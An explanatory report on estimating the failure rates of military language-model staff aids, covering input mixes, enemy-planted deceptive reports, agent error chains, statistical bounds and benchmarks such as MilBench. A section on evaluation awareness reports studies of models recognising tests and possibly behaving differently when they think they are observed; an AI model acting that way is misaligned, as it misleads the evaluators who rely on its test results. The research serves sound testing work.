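In 1943, British intelligence arranged for the Germans to obtain forged letters that pointed to an Allied landing in Greece instead of Sicily. The Germans could not have learned from earlier mail how often to expect such letters, because the British wrote them for this one deception.

The same problem affects a staff aid that reads captured documents or sensor reports. The enemy decides when and how often to plant documents or deceive sensors, so the share of deceptive inputs has no fixed value that staff could estimate from a longer log. The 2% in the hypothetical brigade's table is a guess about the enemy's decisions. If the staff stops trusting one kind of report, the enemy can switch to another.

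Enemies also choose which deceptions to use, so the aid's average failure rate over all possible deceptions understates the danger. Suppose the aid would be misled by one in 1,000 of the false reports an enemy could write. A tester who draws 299 of them at random has a 74% chance of seeing no failure, but an enemy who finds one that works can send it every day. Enemies seldom know which aid a staff uses and cannot see its answers, so their success rate will usually fall between that of a random draw and the worst case.

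The theory of performative prediction covers part of this. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, treats attacks on a model as another case in which people change inputs to get a different outcome. Perdomo and colleagues also include strategic behaviour as a special case, but they assume that the map D(θ) from a deployed model to the resulting data distribution is fixed, so deploying the same model on two dates produces the same distribution. That assumption fails if an opponent learns between those dates.

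No one has published a rate of deceptive inputs to a military decision aid. Even Perdomo and colleagues used real data only as the starting point for their experiment, and relied on their own model of how people respond. An assessor can therefore test the aid against a stated set of deceptions, but cannot weight the results by measured frequency.

Zhao recommends keeping reliability claims separate from security claims, which cover hostile actions. The failure estimate then stays meaningful, because everything in it has a frequency. But a claimed failure rate of 1% may exclude the planted reports that worry a commander most, so the claim should state the exclusion.

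### The aid's answers affect its later inputs

Some aids, known as agents, can use tools such as a database search or a route planner and feed each result into the next step. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, describes such a chain in Maven, which suggests targets, recommends weapons based on stocks and past performance, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. It is unclear which of these steps use a language model. An error in the target, such as the farm vehicle labelled as a tank, would pass to the later steps whatever software performs them.

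Suppose each step in a ten-step chain fails on 1% of correct inputs but on 90% of inputs that already contain an error. Tests on correct inputs will show a 1% failure rate for every step, but in the chain the last step will fail 6.3% of the time, because some of its inputs contain errors from earlier steps. These inputs are harder but belong to the same demand class, so reweighting the test results by class will not give the right figure.

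An aid's answers can also change its later inputs by influencing what happens on the battlefield. An analyst told CBS News that AI builds targeting packages, assigns strike aircraft and other assets, and assesses the damage. If the next strike follows within four hours, the aid's afternoon inputs include damage reports from morning strikes that were chosen partly on the basis of its answers.

No one has published measurements of this effect in staff aids, and the conversation experiments by Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues gave only weak signs of dependence. Clearer evidence comes from *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for measuring whether models can tell tests from real use. Six models judged real coding sessions that various models had taken part in, and the model that produced a session accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like it looked.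 The researchers then deleted up to nine messages from the end of each conversation and had the judging model regenerate them, but the original model still accounted for between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variation.

Replacing the last few messages does not remove the traces left by earlier answers, so replaying an old agent's log has the same flaw as replaying a long conversation.

An assessor can avoid part of this problem by counting the whole run as one demand. The profile then has to describe only what arrives from outside, and the aid produces the intermediate inputs during the test. But testers must still simulate how the databases, the patrols and the enemy would respond in war, so the test still depends on assumptions about the war.

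### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Li and colleagues at LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute gave 12 models 746 conversation records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each was a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

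Li and colleagues also review the results from 2025. Needham and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 records and found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents. However, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that their best model scored below a simple human baseline. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because the records and questions differed.

Other studies measured how often models bring up being tested without being asked. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in its reasoning in up to a third of runs in tests for covert misbehaviour. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model may also distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity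 of six models. The classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones in all six, with AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. Suppose an aid recognises 80% of test items as tests and mistakes 10% of real demands for tests. If it fails on 1% of the demands it classifies as tests and 3% of the others, its failure rate is 1.4% in the test and 2.8% in use. If it fails equally often on both groups, recognising tests does no harm. The AUROC scores measure only how well the model distinguishes tests from real use.

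The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and argues that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

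These figures do not show that a military aid performs better in tests than in war. Li and colleagues took their real conversations from public chats and coding sessions, which are unlike the message traffic in a command post. They also asked the models directly whether a conversation was a test, and regard the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. Most of this research is about safety, such as whether a model conceals bad behaviour, and little of it is about whether a model summarises a patrol report less accurately when it takes the report to be real.

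Models can also mistake real use for a test. In the comparison of coding sessions, genuine sessions received average scores between 0.41 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 means that every question produced the answer "test". A real message about a missile strike on a headquarters could look even more like an invented scenario. If a model is less careful with scenarios it believes are invented, some of the resulting errors would occur in the field.

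A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Reweighting the results cannot correct for this if every test item looks artificial, because there are no results from realistic-looking items to give more weight to. Items taken from exercise logs, in the officers' own words, would probably be harder to recognise than items written in a laboratory, though the controllers' invented events might still reveal that they are tests.

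### Weapons also face assumed threats

One reply to this is that conditions can change after any forecast, and armed forces have always tested weapons for wars they could not foresee. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, explains that operational tests replicate expected combat conditions as closely as possible. Its committee judged that these methods had worked well for most of the service's weapons over 70 years. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends giving testers common, validated simulation tools for AI systems, possibly including models of the adversary's threat. On this view, a staff aid's pass rate is as useful as a missile's hit rate, because both measure performance against an assumed opponent.

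The reply is right about the form of the claim. An army can say that an aid fails on less than 1% of demands under a written profile that includes a stated share of planted reports, just as it can state a missile's hit rate against an aircraft flying at a given speed and height. Both claims can be useful even if the next enemy is different. The reply also works fairly well for the phases of a war, which an OMS/MP already describes for trucks and radios.

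A language model's test results are weaker evidence when wartime inputs differ even slightly from the test inputs. A truck's failure rate changes gradually as the ground gets rougher, so engineers who have tested it on paved roads and across country can estimate how it will do on a track. They can't rely on such estimates for language models, since even a change of prompt format can alter a model's accuracy. Passing a test on one kind of false report is therefore weak evidence that the model will handle a similar one. Opponents can also adapt more quickly, since a faster aircraft takes years to build but someone can write a new false report in an afternoon.

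These are differences of degree. Radio jamming also changes during a war, and soldiers use weapons in ways designers never planned. A staff aid has an advantage over a missile, because testers can run 3,000 new items overnight when the threat changes, although officers still have to score the outputs.

The National Academies committee concluded that traditional test methods were not designed for AI and fail when testers apply them to it. It also concluded that fielded models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data, and it recommended continuing to test and retrain them after fielding. The committee's example is an image recognition model that mislabels an object that was not in its training data. A language model can often handle a report unlike any in its training data, so new conditions do not always cause it to fail.

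The comparison with weapons is least useful for the remaining causes of shift. A language model may recognise that it is being tested, and its users may suddenly find new tasks for it, neither of which happens with a missile. An assumed threat describes only the enemy, so an army that relies on one for a staff aid would also have to write down which officers will use the aid, for what, and with which version of the model.

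## How far a wrong profile moves the failure estimate

An army that bases its staff aid's input profile on an assumed war will get some of the weights wrong. The resulting error in the failure estimate depends on how many demands fall into a different class from the one the army assumed, and on how much the aid's failure rate differs between classes. The hypothetical brigade's aid fails on 1% of routine summaries but on 40% of reports with corrupted or planted content, so its overall failure rate depends heavily on the mix of inputs.

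The table shows three mixes for the same aid. The original and wartime mixes are both hypothetical. A tester who writes 100 items for each class and divides the total number of failures by 400 is using equal weights, perhaps without meaning to.

| Demand class | Failure rate | Original mix | Wartime mix | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine summaries | 1% | 70% | 30% | 25% |
| Questions across several documents | 5% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
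| Conflicting sensor reports | 20% | 8% | 30% | 25% |
| Reports with corrupted or planted content | 40% | 2% | 15% | 25% |
| Overall failure rate | | 4.1% | 13.6% | 16.5% |
| Standard error, 100 tests per class | | 0.9 points | 1.5 points | 1.7 points |

A staff that sends 200 demands a day would see failures rise from about eight a day to 27, although the aid has not changed. Nearly all of the rise comes from the two hardest classes. Conflicting sensor reports gain 22 points of weight and planted reports gain 13, mostly taken from routine summaries.

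An army that expects the original mix and meets the wartime one will underestimate the failure rate by 9.5 points, about six times the larger standard error. With 10,000 tests per class, the standard errors would shrink to 0.09 and 0.15 points, but the estimate would still be 9.5 points too low.

### A ceiling on the error

A tester can calculate the largest error that a given mistake in the weights could cause. The total variation distance between two mixes is half the sum of the differences in their weights, ignoring signs:

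D = ½ (|w₁′ − w₁| + |w₂′ − w₂| + … + |wₙ′ − wₙ|)

It equals the share of demands that would have to change class to turn one mix into the other. The differences between the original and wartime mixes are 40, 5, 22 and 13 points, so D is 0.4. When a demand moves from one class to another, its chance of failure changes by the difference between the two classes' failure rates, which is never more than the gap between the best class and the worst. Therefore:

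change in failure rate ≤ D × (highest class failure rate − lowest class failure rate)

For the brigade, this gives 0.4 × 39 = 15.6 points. The actual change is smaller because most of the demand that shifted away from routine summaries went to classes easier than planted reports. If all of it had shifted to planted reports, the failure rate would have risen by the full 15.6 points, to 19.7%.

The formula also shows how large the error in the weights can be before the aid might miss a requirement. If the army requires a failure rate below 6%, the brigade's aid has a margin of 1.9 points, and 1.9 / 39 is about 0.05. So if more than about 5% of demands could belong to a different class from the one assumed, the tester can't be sure the aid will meet the requirement.

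Wrong weights distort the failure estimate less when the model performs better on the hardest classes. If developers reduced the failure rates on both conflicting and planted reports to 10%, the gap between the best and worst classes would be 9 points. The same wartime shift would then add about 3.4 points, and could add at most 3.6.

The ceiling assumes that the failure rate within each class stays the same. In an earlier example, faster fighting brought more outdated reports and raised the failure rate on conflicting sensor reports from 20% to 30%. If that happened along with the wartime shift, the brigade's overall failure rate would be 16.6% instead of 13.6%.

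### Reweighting old results

If the tester has measured every class, a new mix requires only new arithmetic. Each test result gets an importance weight, which is its class's share of demands in use divided by its class's share of the tests. The estimate is then:

p = (1/n) × Σ (share in use / share of tests) × fail

The sum runs over all n tests, and "fail" is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The table applies the formula to 1,000 tests in the original proportions, with failures at the expected rates.

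| Demand class | Tests | Failures | Importance weight for wartime | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine summaries | 700 | 7 | 0.43 | 3.0 |
| Questions across several documents | 200 | 10 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| Conflicting sensor reports | 80 | 16 | 3.75 | 60.0 |
| Reports with corrupted or planted content | 20 | 8 | 7.50 | 60.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 41 | | 135.5 |

The weighted failure rate is 13.6%, the same as in the wartime column of the first table. This estimate is less precise than would be expected from the number of tests, because 60 of the 135.5 weighted failures come from 20 tests. Its standard error is 2.2 percentage points, about the same as for 210 tests run in the wartime proportions.

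Testers can plan for this by running more tests on rare or difficult classes than the profile calls for, then weighting the results to correct for it. Zhao describes this method, importance sampling, as a way for tests designed to find failures to also give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in use. For the wartime mix, 400 tests divided equally between the brigade's four classes give an estimate with a standard error of 1.5 points, which is more precise than the estimate from 1,000 tests in the original proportions.

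The best way to divide tests among the input types depends on the mix for which the tester wants to estimate the failure rate. For the original mix, the best division is roughly 45% routine summaries, 28% questions across documents, 21% conflicting reports and 6% planted reports. About 610 tests divided this way give as precise an estimate as 1,000 drawn at random from the profile. For the wartime mix, the best shares are about 11%, 20%, 43% and 26%. A tester who doesn't know which mix to expect is better off with a division that works reasonably well for both, such as equal numbers of each type.

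Reweighting cannot make up for a class that nobody tested, because the formula would divide by zero. If the testers had written no planted reports, the failure rate on that class could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The overall failure rate would then be between 3.3% and 5.3% under the original mix, and between 7.6% and 22.6% under the wartime mix. A single planted report among 1,000 tests would help little, because its importance weight under the wartime mix would be 150, and the estimate would differ by 15 points depending on whether the system passed that test.

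### Ranges instead of exact weights

An assessor who is unsure of the weights can give each one a range and calculate the range of possible failure rates. Suppose the staff agrees that routine summaries will make up 40% to 80% of demands, questions across documents 10% to 30%, conflicting reports 5% to 30% and planted reports 0% to 10%. To find the highest failure rate these ranges allow, the assessor gives every class its minimum share, then distributes the rest, filling the classes that fail most often first. This gives a 40/20/30/10 mix and a failure rate of 11.4%. Filling the classes that fail least often first gives the lowest rate, about 2.6%.

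The wartime mix breaks two of these limits because only 30% of its demands are routine summaries and 15% are planted reports. Its failure rate is therefore 13.6%, above the supposed maximum of 11.4%. Ranges help only if they contain the mix that actually occurs, and people who have seen only peacetime work may set them too narrowly.

The most cautious claim covers every possible mix of demands. The worst mix consists entirely of planted reports and gives a failure rate of 40%. This bound requires no weights, but it is too pessimistic to help an army decide whether the aid is worth using. It also depends on how the assessor defined the classes. If planted reports include a rare type that the aid fails on 80% of the time, putting that type in its own class would raise the bound to 80%, even though the aid and the reports had not changed.

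### Estimating the mix during use

Pietrantuono and colleagues object that conservative assessment requires longer and more expensive testing than an accurate estimate would. They treat the unknown weights as random quantities with a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible mix, and they give the failure rate of each class a beta distribution. During use, every request updates the estimated mix, and every success or failure updates the estimated failure rate of its class.

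In one example, a service receives 4,000 requests in five classes and fails on five requests. Its expected failure rate is 0.26% when the least reliable class makes up 10% of requests and the most reliable makes up 40%. Swapping those two shares raises the expected rate to 0.52%.

In the same calculation for the brigade, suppose the assessor initially treats all mixes as equally likely, and a log of 50 demands contains 35 routine summaries, ten questions across documents, four conflicting reports and one planted report. If the class failure rates are known, the expected overall failure rate is 5.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. A log of 5,000 demands in the same proportions gives 4.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The longer log gives a much better estimate of the mix that produced it, but no information about the mix in a war that would bring the failure rate to 13.6%.

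Pietrantuono and colleagues handle changes in the mix of requests by running several versions of the calculation at once. One uses the whole history of requests, another uses only the latest batch, and others can use lengths in between. The assessor relies on the version that best predicts the newest requests. The researchers tested the whole-history and latest-batch versions on simulated data with batches of 40 requests, and changed the mix after the 20th batch. When the change was fairly small, the latest-batch version predicted better until about the 150th batch, some 5,200 requests after the change. A brigade that keeps averaging in its peacetime log could therefore underestimate the failure rate for weeks.

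The method is harder to use for a staff aid for two reasons. It assumes that when the mix changes, only the share of each class changes and the inputs within each class stay the same, which is doubtful for reports written in haste. It also requires someone to notice failures during use. Pietrantuono and colleagues experimented on web services, where a standard code in the reply showed success or failure. A wrong summary from a language model reads as smoothly as a right one, so officers would have to score a sample of the outputs.

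### Clean tests under the wrong profile

The rule that 300 tests without a failure support a claimed failure rate of about 1% also assumes that the test mix matches the mix in use. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what failure-free tests show when the mixes differ. They had in mind the computers that shut down a nuclear reactor when something goes wrong. Engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the one at Britain's Sizewell B power station to support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 demands.

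If nᵢ is the number of clean tests in class i and wᵢ is the class's share of demands in use, the upper bound at 95% confidence is:

p ≤ 3.0 × the largest value of wᵢ / nᵢ

The 3.0 is the natural logarithm of 1/0.05. If the tests match the use, wᵢ / nᵢ is the same for every class, and the formula reduces to 3 divided by the number of tests. Otherwise, the class with the fewest tests for its weight sets the bound. A run with no failures rules out combinations of class failure rates that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. Among the remaining combinations, the one with the highest overall failure rate has all its failures in the class with the fewest tests for its weight.

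The brigade's aid would make some errors in 1,000 tests, but it might make no serious ones. If 1,000 tests in the original proportions produce no serious failures, the upper bound on the serious failure rate is 0.3%. Planted reports make up 15% of the wartime mix but only 20 of the original tests, so the bound under that mix rises to 2.2%, 7.5 times as high. The original tests then give the same bound as 133 clean tests in the wartime proportions.

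Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 failure-free tests across five classes of input, only six of them in the rarest class. If the operational mix matches the test mix, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.1%. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of demands instead of 0.2%, the exact bound rises to 4.0%, about 40 times as high, and their simpler formula gives 5.1%. Adding 300 tests in the rarest class would limit the increase to a factor of 2.3. With 300 more tests in every class, the original bound would hold for any change of up to ten percentage points in a class's share.

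They also warn against an earlier formula by Ehrenberger, which can give bounds that are too low. For this example, it gives about 0.6% when the exact bound is 4.0%. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.2%, but that figure seems to leave out the factor of 3.0.)

The brigade can use the same idea to prepare for both peace and war by basing the number of tests in each class on the larger of the class's two shares. Those larger shares are 70%, 25%, 30% and 15%, so the brigade needs 700, 250, 300 and 150 tests, or 1,400 in total. If all of them pass, the bound of 0.3% holds under either mix and under any other mix in which no class exceeds its larger share. The extra 400 tests equal the original 1,000 multiplied by the variation distance of 0.4.

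If the army knows nothing about the mix, each class needs as many tests as the whole profile would need if the mix were known. Supporting a claimed failure rate of 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure per class, or 1,200 for the brigade's four classes. With 60 classes, it would take 18,000 tests, or 3,000 hours of scoring at ten minutes per output. Testing without knowing the mix is therefore practical only with few classes, and a few broad classes may each combine inputs that differ greatly in difficulty.

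### Changing the mix for real language models

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues developed a method called HIP-LLM that applies much of this reasoning to language models. It divides a model's work into domains, such as coding and reading, and each domain into subdomains. The overall success rate is a weighted sum:

success rate = Σ Wᵢ × (Σ Ωᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ)

Here Wᵢ is the share of domain i, Ωᵢⱼ is the share of subdomain j within that domain, and θᵢⱼ is the success rate in that subdomain. Subdomains in the same domain share prior assumptions, so good results on one kind of coding problem raise the estimate for another, but results in one domain don't affect estimates in other domains. The assessor enters ranges for the prior assumptions, and the method returns a band of estimates that shows how much the answer depends on them.

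HIP-LLM requires a fresh session for every task, every output to count as either a success or a failure, and someone else to supply the weights. In their simulation, the researchers based the weights on the sizes of four public test sets, which gave coding 14.9% and reading 85.1%. They say such weights are not suitable for real deployments.

They then changed the mix between the two reading tests, BoolQ and RACE-H. GPT-4o passed 90.9% of BoolQ and 55.2% of RACE-H, the figures Zhao cites, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 90.0% and 84.0%.

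| Share of questions from RACE-H | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 52% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

These percentages are weighted averages of the two pass rates and omit the method's uncertainty bands. The models look almost equally good at the first mix but are 26 points apart at the last. This follows from the ceiling formula, because the mix shifts by 0.8 for both models, but GPT-4o's two pass rates differ by almost 36 points and Claude's by six.

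GPT-4o's 55.2% may be wrong. The paper's description of the results ranks GPT-4o above Claude Haiku 3.5 on RACE-H, but the table of scores lists Haiku at 85.9%. The arithmetic still works as an illustration, but the figure is weak evidence about GPT-4o.

How much Claude's overall pass rate changes also depends on which classes of demand change in weight. The rate is about 81% with the simulated weights, but it would fall to about 68% if coding made up half the demands, because Claude solved only 45.0% and 49.3% of the problems in the two coding tests.

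In a separate experiment with artificial data, the researchers set the true success rate at 58.6% and compared estimates from three profiles: the true one, one with errors of up to 20%, and one based on the sizes of the test sets. With 1,900 tests, a simple statistical model missed the true rate by 0.8 percentage points using the true profile, and by 1.2 and 1.3 points using the other two. With 19,000 tests, the true profile gave the largest error, 0.7 points.

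This is weak evidence that a wrong profile does little harm. The three profiles never moved that model's estimate by more than half a point, so the wrong mixes must have had nearly the same average success rate as the true one. The results for HIP-LLM itself also contain a mistake, because the reported median for two of the three profiles in the larger test lies below the method's 90% interval, which is impossible.

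### An older dispute

Software engineers have argued since the 1990s about how much an error in the operational profile changes the failure estimate. According to Pietrantuono and colleagues, Musa's *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors* (1994) found that in 99.4% of the configurations studied, the error in the reliability estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the probability of an operation.

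Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, largely agreed. They used reliability-growth models, which predict how a program's failure rate will fall as programmers find and fix faults. Because they knew which faults their program contained, they could compare the predictions with its true reliability under various profiles. Errors in the profile did not heavily affect the accuracy of the predictions, although this depended on the accuracy of the testing.

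In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Mathur and Rego found instead that errors in the estimates grew nonlinearly with errors in the profile. They generated random diagrams representing programs, introduced errors into the profiles and calculated estimates with four reliability models. Pietrantuono and colleagues describe the growth as linear, but it was nonlinear according to the study's abstract. They think studies contradict each other because the results depend on the reliability model and the case studied.

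The weighted sum helps explain why Musa found so little sensitivity. In a program with 20 operations that contribute equally to the failure rate, overstating one operation's frequency by 50% raises the estimate by at most 2.5%. But a large profile error can still change the estimate a lot, even if only a fifth of the error carries through. In the brigade's example, the share of planted reports rises from 2% to 15%, an increase of 650%. A fifth of that is 130%, but the overall failure rate rises by 230% because other weights change as well.

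Language models may be more sensitive to profile errors than the programs in these studies. Programmers who test and repair ordinary software tend to remove the faults that cause the most failures, which brings the failure rates of different operations closer together. Suppose a repaired program's four operations fail at rates of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4%. Changing from the original mix to the wartime one would multiply its overall failure rate by 1.6, compared with 3.3 for the brigade's aid. This may be why Pasquini and colleagues found that the effect of a wrong profile depended on the testing. Developers can also improve a language model on its weak classes, but they seldom have a single fault to remove, so large differences between classes may remain.

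The errors in a military profile are probably larger, because a war can add new classes of demand and an enemy chooses some of the inputs. Even if the profile weights each class accurately, officers' wording could change the failure rate within a class.

But if an aid failed at similar rates in every class, even large errors in its profile would change the failure estimate little, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the two reading tests. No one has published class-by-class failure rates for a military staff aid, so it is unclear which of the two models such an aid would resemble.

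## Tests that do not sample from use, and what their scores mean

Several groups have published test scores for military language models, but most took their questions from exam papers, doctrine and invented scenarios, not from records of what officers ask. The failure rate on such a test can be far from the rate in use. For the hypothetical brigade, equal numbers of tests in each class gave a failure rate of 16.5%, compared with 4.1% under its original mix. These tests can still be useful, but what they can show depends on how the testers chose their cases.

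### Three ways to choose cases

Coverage testing spreads tests over the conditions an aid might meet, regardless of how often each one occurs. The command post had 2,949,120 combinations of intent, document type, retrieval state and sensor feeds, too many to test them all. Testers can instead use a covering array, a list of tests in which every pair of values appears together at least once. The 15 document types and 12 intents alone form 180 pairs, and a well-built array can cover all the other pairs in the same 180 tests. Covering every group of three values would take at least 720 tests.

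A covering array tests each combination of a few conditions at least once. This suits ordinary software, because many of its failures come from one condition or two acting together, and a program that handles a case once will usually handle it again. A language model may fail on a case it has already handled. If a stale feed and a request for a comparison together cause an error half the time, a single test of that pair has an even chance of passing. The pass rate also reflects a mix of conditions very unlike that of a typical command post. If each of six feeds spends a quarter of the tests in each of its four states, all six are current in about one test in 4,096, so an array of 180 tests would probably include no demand from an ordinary quiet night.

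A designed experiment varies conditions according to a plan, so that testers can see which ones affect performance. Suppose testers run 400 summaries, 100 for each combination of report count (one or five) and report age (current or outdated). With one report, the failure rate rises from 1% to 3% when the report is outdated. With five, it rises from 4% to 16%. Outdated reports therefore increase the failure rate more when the aid has to combine several of them. A random sample of 400 real demands might contain too few such cases to show this. Testers often then fit a curve to the results to predict the failure rate for three reports, which works only if performance changes smoothly between the tested points.

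In a fault-seeking test, the tester tries to make the aid fail and uses each result to choose the next attempt. A tester who notices that the aid misdates a report filed just after midnight might change the time zone, then the format, then the unit, to find out what causes the error. The test produces a list of weaknesses. If 30 of 100 attempts make the aid fail, the 30% reflects the tester's skill as much as the aid's quality. If none do, the army knows only that this tester found nothing with this much effort.

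### Finding faults or estimating reliability

Software engineers have long debated whether testers should look for faults or sample from use. Zhao compares the first to driving lessons and the second to a driving test. An instructor makes the learner repeat difficult manoeuvres, while an examiner follows a set protocol to decide whether the learner can drive safely under normal conditions.

The usual evidence for sampling from use is Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM software, which found faults that each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of running. IBM learned of these faults only because many customers ran the same products. With 1,000 installations, such a fault causes a failure about once every five years. If a test team removed a hundred of them, no single customer would notice.

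Earlier studies compared the two approaches by how likely each was to reveal a failure. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998), Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini proposed a better measure, delivered reliability, which is how reliable the program is after programmers have fixed everything the tests revealed. Using simple mathematical models of programs and testing, they found cases in which each approach did better. They also advised caution in interpreting such theoretical comparisons, because delivered reliability has unusual statistical properties even in simple models.

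Either random sampling or deliberate fault-seeking can work better, depending on the aid's weaknesses. Suppose one aid has a weakness that affects 1% of demands and 50 others that each affect one demand in 100,000, for a total failure rate of 1.05%. A random sample of 300 demands has a 95% chance of revealing the common weakness, and fixing it would reduce the failure rate to 0.05%. A fault-seeker who finds 40 of the rare weaknesses but misses the common one would reduce the rate only to 1.01%. Suppose a second aid has a single weakness that affects one demand in 10,000. A random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of revealing it, but a tester who suspects where it lies, and whose attempts trigger it one time in 50, has a 99.8% chance of finding it in 300 attempts.

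Both calculations assume that developers can remove a weakness without affecting anything else. This is often nearly true of ordinary software, but retraining a language model on its failures may correct only those examples, or worsen its answers to other questions. Developers therefore need new test items after each repair, because the model may have learned only the old ones.

### Average and worst-case performance

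The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) challenges the assumption that performance varies continuously between tested points. Designed experiments rely on this assumption when they estimate performance between those points by interpolation. They also assume that the scatter at the tested points limits the error in between. Machine-learning models often violate both assumptions, so designed experiments tend to make them look more predictable than they are and to miss their worst behaviour.

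According to the guidebook, engineers know in advance most of the conditions in which physical systems change behavior abruptly, such as speeds near that of sound. For most machine-learning models, no theory predicts where abrupt changes will occur, and performance can be unacceptable at scattered points throughout the range of conditions, not only at its edges.

Some limits of language models are known in advance. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes an Army model that could process at most 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 English words, and that invented more material as its input approached that length. A tester who tried reports of 500 and 1,500 words and extended the trend to 2,900 would probably have predicted too few errors, but could have avoided the mistake by reading the model's specification. A tester could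 not learn from any specification that an aid confuses two units with similar names only when both appear in the same sentence.

The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, and suggests that each may need different methods. Designed experiments may be adequate for the average. To find the worst case, testers need to make a sequence of deliberate attempts to cause failures between the planned test points. Developers can sometimes reduce extreme errors by accepting a higher average error, so a buyer who sees only averages might choose badly. For a brigade, an aid that fails on 3% of demands overall but on 60% of those involving outdated reports may be worse than one that fails on 4% overall and on at most 10% under any condition.

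The worst result in a large test is partly due to luck. Suppose an aid fails 5% of the time under each of 60 conditions, and testers run 20 items under each one. The chance that at least one condition will show a failure rate of 20% or more is about 60%. Testers can check whether a weakness is real by running new items under the conditions that looked worst. The failure rate will stay high if the weakness is real, but will usually fall back towards 5% if the first result was due to chance.

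The guidebook gives reasons for its warning that designed experiments overstate predictability but doesn't measure by how much, and the amount surely varies between models. It also describes the testing of generative AI as "in its infancy". Jordan and Sparrow's presentation on the guidebook, *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), listed generative AI among the topics for a planned second edition. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which followed in September, excludes decision aids that do not physically act, and DoD Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI. None of these documents explains in detail how to test the brigade's aid.

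### MilBench

MilBench is a set of multiple-choice tests that the US Army's Research and Analysis Center built to check whether further training on Army documents had improved its own TRACLM models. Four of its tasks come from MilGLUE, an earlier collection by MIT Lincoln Laboratory and an Army programme office. In each, the model fills in a missing word, decides whether one sentence follows another, recognises a paraphrase or judges whether two sentences mean the same. Each of these tasks has 10,000 items. A fifth task has 577 questions from West Point courses and Army officer education, some of them outdated ones that Ruiz and Sell found in online study guides.

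The MilGLUE tasks, some of which had nearly a million records, were reduced by sorting the records into topics and choosing 10,000 for each task. The paper reports that this kept the original mix of topics, but the procedure it prints takes records from each topic in turn, which would give large and small topics roughly equal numbers of records. Even a sample that matched the original mix exactly would not represent what soldiers ask, because MilGLUE is not a record of their questions.

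To score each answer, a program takes the most probable valid choice among the model's five most probable next tokens. TRACLM-v3, the Army's best model, averaged 69.2% over the five Army tasks and two general ones, compared with 66.0% for the larger Mixtral model and 63.1% for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

This ranking depends on giving every task equal weight. On the officer-education questions alone, Llama 3 led with 72.9%, followed by Mixtral with 70.3% and TRACLM-v3 with 69.9%. These scores correspond to 417, 402 and 400 correct answers out of 572, so the published percentages seem to leave out five of the 577 questions. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the three models could easily rank differently on another set of questions.

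Some scores may partly reflect the answer format. Mixtral scored 43.8% on the yes-or-no paraphrase task, where guessing would give about 50% if the answers were balanced. Ruiz and Sell mention other flaws, including exam questions that refer to missing context, and say that the tasks are not final.

MilBench worked well for its original purpose. The officer-education score rose from 31.5% for the first TRACLM model to 57.7% for the second and 69.9% for the third, differences far larger than the standard error. Ruiz and Sell hope to add exams from more stages of an Army career to compare a model with, say, an average captain. But a captain's exam score does not show how often that captain will misread a logistics return at night, and a model's score shows even less about the errors it will make in use, because models and people tend to fail on different things.

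### EdgeRunner's military tests

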